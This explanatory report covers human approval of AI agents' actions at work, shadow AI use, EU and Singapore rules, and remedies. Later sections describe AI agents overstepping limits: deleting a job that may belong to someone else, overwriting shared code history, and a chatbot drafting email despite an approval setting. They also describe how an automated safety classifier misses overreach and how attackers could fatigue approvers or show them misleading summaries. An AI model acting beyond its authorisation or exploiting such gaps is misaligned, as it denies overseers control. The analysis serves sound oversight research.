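The value of *h*, 0.136, comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with prompts off, so *a* is set to 0.75. Nobody has measured *s* or *r* for a typical employer, so their values, 0.7 and 0.3, are assumptions. The result is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company.

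Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions. Of these, 300 are in unapproved tools and go through. Prompts appear for 525 of the other 700, and people stop about 71 of those 525. Reviewers then catch 30 per cent of the remaining 629, or about 189. Together the safeguards catch about 260 of the 1,000, or 26 per cent.

If the company replaces the prompts with an automated check that stops 89 per cent of harmful actions in all approved use, as Anthropic's did in the same experiment, the check stops 623 of the 700 and reviewers catch 23 of the other 77. The total share of harmful actions caught rises to about 65 per cent. Of the missed actions, 54 are in approved tools and 300 are in unapproved ones, so unapproved use is now by far the largest gap.

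The 65 per cent figure is probably optimistic. Anthropic tested its check on clearly dangerous commands, but a merge that mixes up two firms looks much like any other merge. The check also sets aside only those standing permissions broad enough to run any code, so narrower ones still let actions through unchecked, and users can switch to a mode with no checks. If a quarter of approved activity skipped the check, the total would fall to about 54 per cent.

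### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Caught with prompts (per cent) | Caught with automated check (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 65 |
| Half of activity is in approved tools (*s* = 0.5) | 19 | 46 |
| Nine-tenths of activity is in approved tools (*s* = 0.9) | 33 | 83 |
| Review catches one in ten (*r* = 0.1) | 13 | 63 |
| Review catches six in ten (*r* = 0.6) | 45 | 67 |
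| Prompts appear for all approved activity (*a* = 1) | 28 | no change |
| People stop three times as many actions (*h* = 0.408) | 36 | no change |

Turning every prompt back on adds less than two percentage points to the total, because people approve most of the harmful actions anyway. Removing all prompts would lower the total only to 21 per cent. Later review makes a much larger difference when the company relies on prompts, but it adds very little once an automated check has stopped most of the harm. The total can't exceed *s*, however good the safeguards on the approved agent are.

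Harmful actions may not be spread evenly between approved and unapproved tools. If actions in unapproved tools were twice as likely to be harmful, those tools would account for 46 per cent of harmful actions, and the safeguards would catch only 20 per cent. If employees used unapproved agents mainly for trivial jobs, the safeguards would catch more than 26 per cent. The value of *a* is probably too high, because standing permissions also remove many prompts from sessions that begin with prompts on. The formula also counts every harmful action equally, although one deleted database is worse for a company than ten wrong addresses.

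### When one tired person does both checks

The formula multiplies the two chances of failure, which is correct only if an action that gets past the prompt is no more likely than any other to get past the review. That is unlikely if Marta approves the merges in the morning and reviews the records in the afternoon, because whatever made her careless at the prompt may still affect her during the review.

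Suppose each of her two checks catches half of the bad merges on average. If the checks were independent, together they would catch 75 per cent. But suppose half her days are good ones, when each check catches 90 per cent, and half are bad ones, when each catches 10 per cent. Together the checks then catch 99 per cent on good days and 19 per cent on bad days, an average of 59 per cent. Each check still catches half on average, but together they catch less because they tend to fail on the same days.

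In the main example this matters less, because the prompts catch so little. Even if reviewers would have caught everything that people stopped at the prompts, the total would fall only from 26 to 21 per cent. A bigger risk is that the first check makes the second one worse. Marta may assume in the afternoon that she had a good reason for approving a merge in the morning, and a colleague may relax because Marta has already approved it. If that lowered *r* from 0.3 to 0.1, the total would fall to 13 per cent.

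Rest would not always help, either. If Marta doesn't know that two firms with the same name are separate businesses, she will probably miss the mistake even when she is rested.

Human and automated checks can miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only six of the 116 (5 per cent) that it missed. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the dangerous commands software misses are also hard for people to recognise.

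An attacker could deliberately make several checks fail. In a report on managing agent risks that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Google DeepMind work describing two possible attacks of this kind. One would wear approvers down with requests. The other would show them harmless-looking summaries, which would also mislead any reviewer who relied on them.

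### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and its human oversight rules apply to those it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. An employer is usually a deployer.

The main oversight rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

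According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer that deploys a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined by the Act, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Before using the system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

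The words "authority" and "support" could cover some of the obstacles that lead to workarounds, such as a reviewer having too little time. But neither article sets a minimum share of harmful actions that people must catch. A system could have clear prompts, a working stop button and well-trained overseers while *h* was still 0.136. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that is effective oversight.

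Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. As worded, Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for people overseeing the system to be aware of the bias. The provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer deploying the system sets the deadlines and usage targets that encourage people to click without reading.

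In one case, remote biometric identification, the Act bars a deployer from acting on a result such as a face match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Separate verification avoids relying on one tired person, but two people who both trust the system can still make the same mistake.

### Which workplace uses count as high-risk

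Most uses of AI agents at work probably fall outside the Act's high-risk employment category. That category covers systems for recruiting people, deciding their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to their behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating them. *Recital 57* explains that such systems can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights. An agent that corrects customer records or writes code doesn't normally do any of this, though it could be high-risk under another category.

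In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a system that allocates a law firm's cases according to how its lawyers behave is high-risk, but one that tracks parcels and alerts an employee to errors is not. Software that only compiles attendance records for managers is exempt because it doesn't evaluate anyone.

A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person nominally makes the decisions. In another of the Commission's examples, a ride-hailing platform's pay system is high-risk even though people formally oversee it. In practice, the algorithm sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change it. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that a recruitment system can also be covered even if a person makes the final decision.

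The Act could therefore regulate the monitoring of Marta more strictly than the agent she supervises. A tool that only counts her queries is probably not an AI system. But if her employer used AI to score how well she worked with the agent, and considered the score when deciding on promotions, that system would probably be high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality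 management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Employers preparing now have the wording of the law but little detail on what effective oversight involves.

### Whether oversight rules make weak systems acceptable

Requiring human oversight can do harm if people can't provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

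The second part of the argument is that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm because a person will supposedly correct it, then blame that person when it fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. Green holds the police leadership and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to put the system into use.

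A company could make the same mistake with Marta by letting the agent edit all 40,000 customer records because company policy requires her to approve every merge. If a bad merge gets through, the log contains her name, even though she didn't choose the agent or set the deadline.

Green has stronger evidence for the first part of the argument than for the second. The cases show officials citing human discretion to defend an algorithm, but they can't show that the officials would have rejected it otherwise. Much of the research on human judgement concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas Marta can often check whether two firms are the same. One study that Green cites found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

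*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems, but replies that researchers have not paid enough attention to when oversight is effective. If some conditions make it work, it makes sense to require them. Green agrees that some improvement is likely, and cites evidence that people make better use of an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

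They differ mainly over what should happen until more is known. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

The calculation supports Green's warning about false confidence, since the catch rate could be 26 per cent under a policy that promises human approval of every action. It doesn't support abandoning human checks, because later review accounts for most of what the safeguards catch in the version with prompts. That result depends on the assumed value of *r*.

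### Singapore's guidance on approval fatigue

Singapore's framework for agents, which IMDA updated in May 2026 as guidance for any organisation that uses them, deals with approval fatigue more directly than the EU's oversight rules do. It says people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and recommends saving approvals for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, a company can require the approver to give a written reason. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

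Cutting prompts need not lower *a* much, because *a* depends on the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt. Suppose a company removes nine in ten prompts, but 60 per cent of the approved agent's harmful actions still trigger one, and people then stop half of these. With *s* and *r* unchanged, the total would rise from 26 to 36 per cent. The gain depends on how people respond, and IMDA gives no measurements showing that their attention would improve this much.

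Bengio and colleagues also think it is impossible for people to approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They recommend graduated autonomy, in which a company relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But the evidence of reliability may come from the approvals. If Marta rejects almost nothing because she has stopped reading what she approves, her company might conclude that the agent is reliable and remove more checks.

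### What an auditor would see

An auditor could find all of a company's records in order and still learn little about how many harmful actions got through.

In the main example, people approved about 454 of the 525 harmful actions that triggered a prompt. Each approval would have a name and a time, so an auditor looking for missing approvals would find none. Hospital scan records had the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between reconstructing an agent's actions and understanding them. A good log might allow both, but it wouldn't show whether Marta understood a merge when she approved it.

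Usage counts can overstate how much agent work happens in approved tools. A dashboard might show that 95 of 100 employees used the approved agent this week, but some of the 95 may also have used an unapproved one. Manufactured usage makes the unapproved work harder to see. Suppose staff take 700 actions in the approved agent and 300 in unapproved ones, then add 500 pointless actions in the approved agent to meet a target. The approved share rises from 70 to 80 per cent, but the 300 unapproved actions carry the same risk as before.

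A tool inventory may list an owner, a version and an approval date for every product in it, but nothing in the inventory shows that Tom's agent is missing. An entry can also be out of date if the supplier has since added AI features. To find these gaps, an auditor would have to compare the inventory with another source, such as a scan of company laptops.

Besides rejection rates and response times, IMDA suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These figures can reveal someone who approves everything in a second. But if staff know an auditor checks response times, they can wait before clicking. Green objects that frequent overrides don't show that a check works either, because people often override the wrong decisions. If Marta rejected 20 of 300 merges and all 20 were good, her rejection rate would look healthy even though she had approved every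 bad merge.

To find out how many bad merges Marta missed, someone has to check a sample of those she approved against a source other than the agent's log. Suppose she rejected five bad merges and approved 295 others. An auditor picks 59 of the 295 at random, compares them with the official company register and finds three bad ones. That suggests about 15 among all 295, so Marta caught roughly five of 20 bad merges, or 25 per cent. The estimate is very rough because the sample contained only three errors, but the auditor could not have made one from the approval log alone.

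## Changes that reduce harmful workarounds

If a company finds that Marta approved too many bad merges, it could add prohibitions, ask staff to make fewer decisions, let software make some of those decisions, or remove whatever got in her way. These remedies target different causes of workarounds, and some don't remove the cause. Some of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, but one source proposes a method that its author had not yet tested.

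### Bans and approved alternatives

Tom pays for his own agent because the company's agent fails at his work. A ban on unapproved AI tools doesn't change that, although it is easy to announce and understand.

In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) model staff use of personal AI accounts for work and find that prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. Canale and Soulis cite this result in arguing that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. The model scores five levels of company policy, from a bare ban to continuous monitoring with automatic enforcement. One of its main measures is the share of the protection in official AI risk frameworks that a company can't enforce on accounts it doesn't own.

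gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of seven technical controls in use)

The seven controls include software that stops people from pasting confidential files into a website. Using all seven reduces the gap from 0.77 to 0.08. A ban alone doesn't reduce the gap because it uses none of them.

The model also uses the ban as its starting level, so the ban's score could not have differed from that level. A ban that deterred half the staff would get the same score as one that everybody ignored. Bello and Hastings varied some of their assumptions and found the same pattern each time, but they acknowledge that this follows from the model's structure. They describe the model as directional, not empirical. The model doesn't show that approved alternatives work either. Bello and Hastings recommend giving staff a capable approved tool, but they scored only the technical controls because they had no sound way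 to quantify training, accountability or culture.

Their real cases include no before-and-after figures. One is Samsung's ban on generative AI. In another, from 2026, a community bank employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on company computers would not stop uploads from a personal device, but tighter access might keep the data off that device.

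A hospital's experience is closer to a before-and-after comparison, although it didn't involve AI. For *Digital Desire Paths*, Wiesche, Böhm and Schermann (2024) interviewed ten doctors, security staff and IT managers there. Doctors were copying patient records to USB sticks, against the privacy policy, to finish their paperwork at home. When the IT department disabled the USB ports, doctors emailed the records to themselves, although they knew this was riskier. The IT department couldn't block email because the hospital depended on it. Disabling the ports therefore moved some of the copying to a channel that was harder to close. It may still have reduced the total, because the interviews don't show how many records left the hospital before or after the change.

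The evidence that good approved tools reduce unapproved use also comes mainly from interviews. The Australian infrastructure operators, for example, said that approved tools reduced such use but didn't end it. An approved tool has to do the work well, and the company has to pay for it and assess its security.

The benefit also depends on the approved tool's safeguards. In the previous section's calculation, moving more agent activity into approved tools raised the share of harmful actions caught, and the increase was much larger with an automated check than with approval prompts. Persuading Tom to switch does much less good if nobody reads the approval prompts in his new agent.

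### Better-timed checks and clearer prompts

A company can keep human approval but ask for it less often, or give approvers better information. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an agent should pause to minimize the user's time on the whole task.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and goes wrong at step two. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. With an extra check after step five, it redoes only four, which takes 80 seconds. But if the agent goes wrong at step nine, the extra check finds nothing and only adds time. Zhou and colleagues weight these outcomes by the chance of an error at each step, then choose the checks with the lowest expected time.

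In a test of the method, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the extra checks and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early and by 2 per cent when it did so midway, but added 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late.

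The experiment measured time but did not measure harm. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, and the method assumed that agents completed only about a third of tasks without one. Agents have become much more reliable since, so the same method would now call for fewer checks. It also assumes that an agent can fix a mistake by redoing the work, which is true of a shopping basket but not of an email already sent to a customer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

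Marta could still use the finding about early mistakes. If the agent paused after its first 20 merges, she could compare those carefully with the company register. A misunderstanding about which firms are the same would then affect 20 records instead of 300.

A well-timed approval prompt doesn't help if it leaves out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice lines into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed that recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains invoice lines.

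In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced the approval rate to 43 per cent. A full log of the agent's steps, shown with the user's original instructions, reduced it to 32.5 per cent. The fourth prompt gave the same facts as the log and also stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one. With that prompt, people approved 24 per cent of the unsafe requests.

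More information seems to help, but the further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from 20 points better to four points worse. Compared with the short description, the fourth prompt also reduced approval of safe requests from 92 to 86 per cent and raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. At that speed, 300 merges would take Marta two and three-quarter hours. An employer can therefore use such prompts for only a small number of actions. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand.

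### Letting employees write the rules

Employees could also decide once, in advance, what their agents may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant that took the same 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of these, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the person's instructions.

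Some participants approved or refused each action. Others had an automated reviewer that let eight actions through and referred ten to them. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided case by case and 54 per cent for those with the automated reviewer. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers' blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the case-by-case group's and 14.5 points lower than the automated-review group's. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

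The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back as prompts. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions in those prompts, compared with 40 per cent among people who decided case by case. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead were permitted by an "allow" rule.

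Yan doesn't know why rule-writers approved so much. They may have felt that choosing "ask" was already a precaution. The comparison is also uneven, because the most cautious people could choose "never" and would then get no prompts for those actions. The study simulated a single day, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial recruitment, although the results without them were similar.

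Writing rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent on the rules. That initial effort would matter less over months of use. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a staff survey about control would not have revealed the difference in protection.

The choices about private information suggest that rules work better when the people writing them know what the tasks require. None of the assigned tasks required private information, so "never" would have stopped two overreaching actions without blocking any necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". They couldn't know what the day would involve, but an employer often knows more. Marta's company knows in advance that correcting an address doesn't require payment data, so it can forbid that access itself and spare her the prompt. It would have to keep such rules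 narrow, because participants' "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that their tasks required.

Current products don't make it easy to combine firm limits with few permission prompts. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents in mid-2026. The proposals had three main aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents tended either to constantly ask the user for approval or to have a language model review actions, with little explanation of its decisions.

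### Automated review in place of prompts

With an automated check, no one has to review hundreds of nearly identical requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes one such check. Some actions skip it, including reading files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything covered by a narrow standing permission. Most others, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

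The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out what the agent has read, because a web page or file could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it looks suspicious.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and blocks when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. It mainly checks whether the user authorised this particular action. In one incident, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The check should block such a guess, tell the agent why, and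 send it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

In the March tests, the quick judgement alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overreaching ones. With the second judgement, the check blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, based on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. But it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The check also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

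Even if a check rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are harmful. At these rates, the check would block about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless actions. An employee who looked into the blocks would find that about five in six were mistakes, and might start to dismiss later ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Yan cites a separate stress test in which automated permission systems let some overreaching actions through when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Clearer instructions should therefore help, though they take employees some effort to write.

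Anthropic says it strengthened the check after testing it internally and with outside attackers, before making it the default on several plans in August 2026. The check's 89 per cent catch rate in the experiment with paid testers doesn't measure the improvement, because the dangerous commands there differed from the 52 earlier cases. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started with the check on, with some exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

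Companies have reasons besides safety to adopt auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website about three business customers, argues that manual approval becomes a bottleneck when agents work for hours or in parallel. The customers' use of auto mode shows that they find it practical, but not that it has reduced harm.

### Who can see what the software approved

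Automated review can make decisions that employees and employers think a person is making. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking them. When they asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn this off except by removing its access to the tool. A draft does little harm, but an employee with this setting could reasonably believe that she had approved everything the agent did, and an auditor who relied on the setting would make the same mistake.

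Approval prompts arguably gave people little control, since most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. An employer may also gain some control by automating the decision. Anthropic lets customers define which systems its automated check treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows. Marta's company could have it block any merge of two firms with different registration numbers, and the rule would apply as strictly to the three-hundredth merge as to the first.

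This addresses the loss of control well, but it does less to make decisions visible. The check gives a reason when it blocks an action, but it clears most of the actions it reviews using only the quick judgement, which produces no written reasoning. An auditor could learn that the software allowed a merge but not why. Employers should at least be able to see which actions a person approved and which the software approved. The product should also clearly show when automated review is on. Michael and Roesner found that Codex does this through a setting that is off until the user turns it on.

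The effect of automated review also depends on what happens after the software spots a problem. The automated reviewer in Yan's experiment flagged all seven overreaching actions but left the decision to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. Claude Code's check blocks first and involves a person only after repeated blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who actually examines every action may still catch more than the check does.

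### Finding the obstacle behind a workaround

Marta borrowed Tom's password because of a nine-day wait that better prompts and automated checks don't shorten. In *A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds*, Alter (2015) proposes a method for finding such obstacles before a system goes into use.

The designers first describe the work on a single page. They then list obstacles staff could meet, using a checklist of common ones such as built-in delays, frequent interruptions and unnecessary authorisations. For each obstacle, they list possible workarounds, using real examples as a guide. In one example, people split a 6,000-euro transaction in two to stay below a 5,000-euro limit. The designers consider whether each workaround would get the job done, whether managers would notice, and how it would affect the employee and others in the organisation.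 Finally, they decide whether to change the design.

Suppose Marta's company plans to require a senior colleague's approval for any batch of more than 100 merges. As in the example of the split transaction, Marta might submit batches of 99 to avoid the rule. The company could instead require approval for any merge where both firms have placed recent orders. Mixing up those firms would do the most damage, and Marta couldn't avoid this rule by splitting the batch.

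Alter presented the method as a proposal and named building and testing a prototype as the next step. The method takes time from people who know the work well, and they won't think of everything. But it assumes that staff may not follow the official process, which is more realistic than what ordinary system design assumes.

A company can also learn from workarounds after they appear. Wiesche and colleagues call these "digital desire paths", after the tracks people wear into grass where planners put no path. At the hospital that had disabled its USB ports, doctors began using a spare field in the records system to mark patients with especially sensitive information, and agreed among themselves not to take those patients' records home. The IT department accepted the arrangement because it reduced the risk and still let doctors work from home, and the researchers found no further workaround.

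The researchers treat this outcome as a success because it satisfied both sides. It is less satisfactory for patients, because taking the other records home still broke the privacy policy. The hospital had learned that the doctors wanted to spend evenings with their families. Instead of accepting their solution, it might have met that need with a secure way to open records from home, without records leaving its systems. Similarly, Marta's company could respond to the borrowed password by granting permissions within an hour, which would take some staff time but remove the reason for sharing passwords.

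Sometimes the employer's own target was the obstacle. When MedTech Corp halved its required number of queries, most of the activity that disappeared was filler.

A company has to hear about a workaround to find the obstacle behind it. Canale and Soulis's detector informs users of the company's policy without blocking the agent, which could give them a chance to explain what the approved agent lacks. Canale and Soulis tested how well the detector finds agents, but not whether the notice changes what people do. If the notice appeared often, employees might click it away as they do approval prompts.

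### When monitoring drives a workaround out of sight

Monitoring raises employees' chance of being caught using a workaround, which is one factor they weigh in Alter's theory. Wiesche and colleagues' study of a carmaker, based on 18 interviews and visits to its offices, shows both the effect of monitoring and a way it can fail.

The carmaker's engineers moved between workstations and disliked logging in each time, so they left the machines unlocked all day. To stop this, the IT department required a company ID card in the machine as well as a password. It assumed people would take the card with them because they needed it to open doors and buy lunch. Some engineers reported their cards lost, got new ones and left the old cards, which still worked, in the machines.

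IT staff then inspected the offices, confiscated the cards and called in their owners to explain themselves. This deterred most of the engineers. The ones who continued included people with roles in several departments, who had to switch workstations most often. They broke or cut their cards so that an inspector glancing at the machine wouldn't see them in the slot.

Inspections like these can seem more successful than they are. Suppose 100 engineers leave cards in their machines, inspections persuade 80 to stop, and 15 of the other 20 break their cards. Inspectors now find five cards instead of 100, a fall of 95 per cent, but the number of engineers leaving cards has fallen by only 80 per cent. The study has no such counts, but the same could happen with unapproved agents. If Tom's company scanned its laptops and disciplined anyone with an agent, some employees would stop using them, while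 others might move the work to a computer at home. The next scan would find fewer agents, and the company would know less about those still in use.

Employees may also become less willing to talk. At the carmaker, they were uncomfortable discussing workarounds while the researchers were recording, but spoke freely once the recorder was off. A company that uses monitoring mainly to punish people could fail to learn why they use workarounds, which it needs to know to fix the cause. Monitoring is likely to be more useful if employees can also ask for a better tool and get a quick answer, though the carmaker's case doesn't test the two together.

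The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unapproved tools | None; the need remains | Weak: a model that assumes the result, and cases without figures | May move use to channels that are harder to see |
| Good approved alternative | Approved tool can't do the work | Limited: mainly interviews | Licences and security assessment |
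| Better-timed checks | Mistakes that people find too late | Moderate for saving time; no test of harm prevented | Extra interruptions when mistakes come late |
| Prompts that show consequences | Too little information to decide | Moderate: one experiment with 80 people | About twice as long per decision |
| Rules written by employees | Repeated prompts | Moderate evidence against: weaker blocking in one experiment | False sense of control |
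| Automated check | Inattention to routine prompts | Fairly strong for clear dangers, but mostly from the vendor | Missed overreach and less visible decisions |
| Anticipating workarounds during design | Obstacles that designers overlooked | Untested proposal | Time from experienced staff |
| Redesign after a workaround appears | Conflict between a rule and the work | Limited: one case study | Redesign work, or accepting some of the risk |
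| Monitoring staff | Low chance of detection | Limited: one case study, not about AI | Less privacy and better-hidden workarounds |
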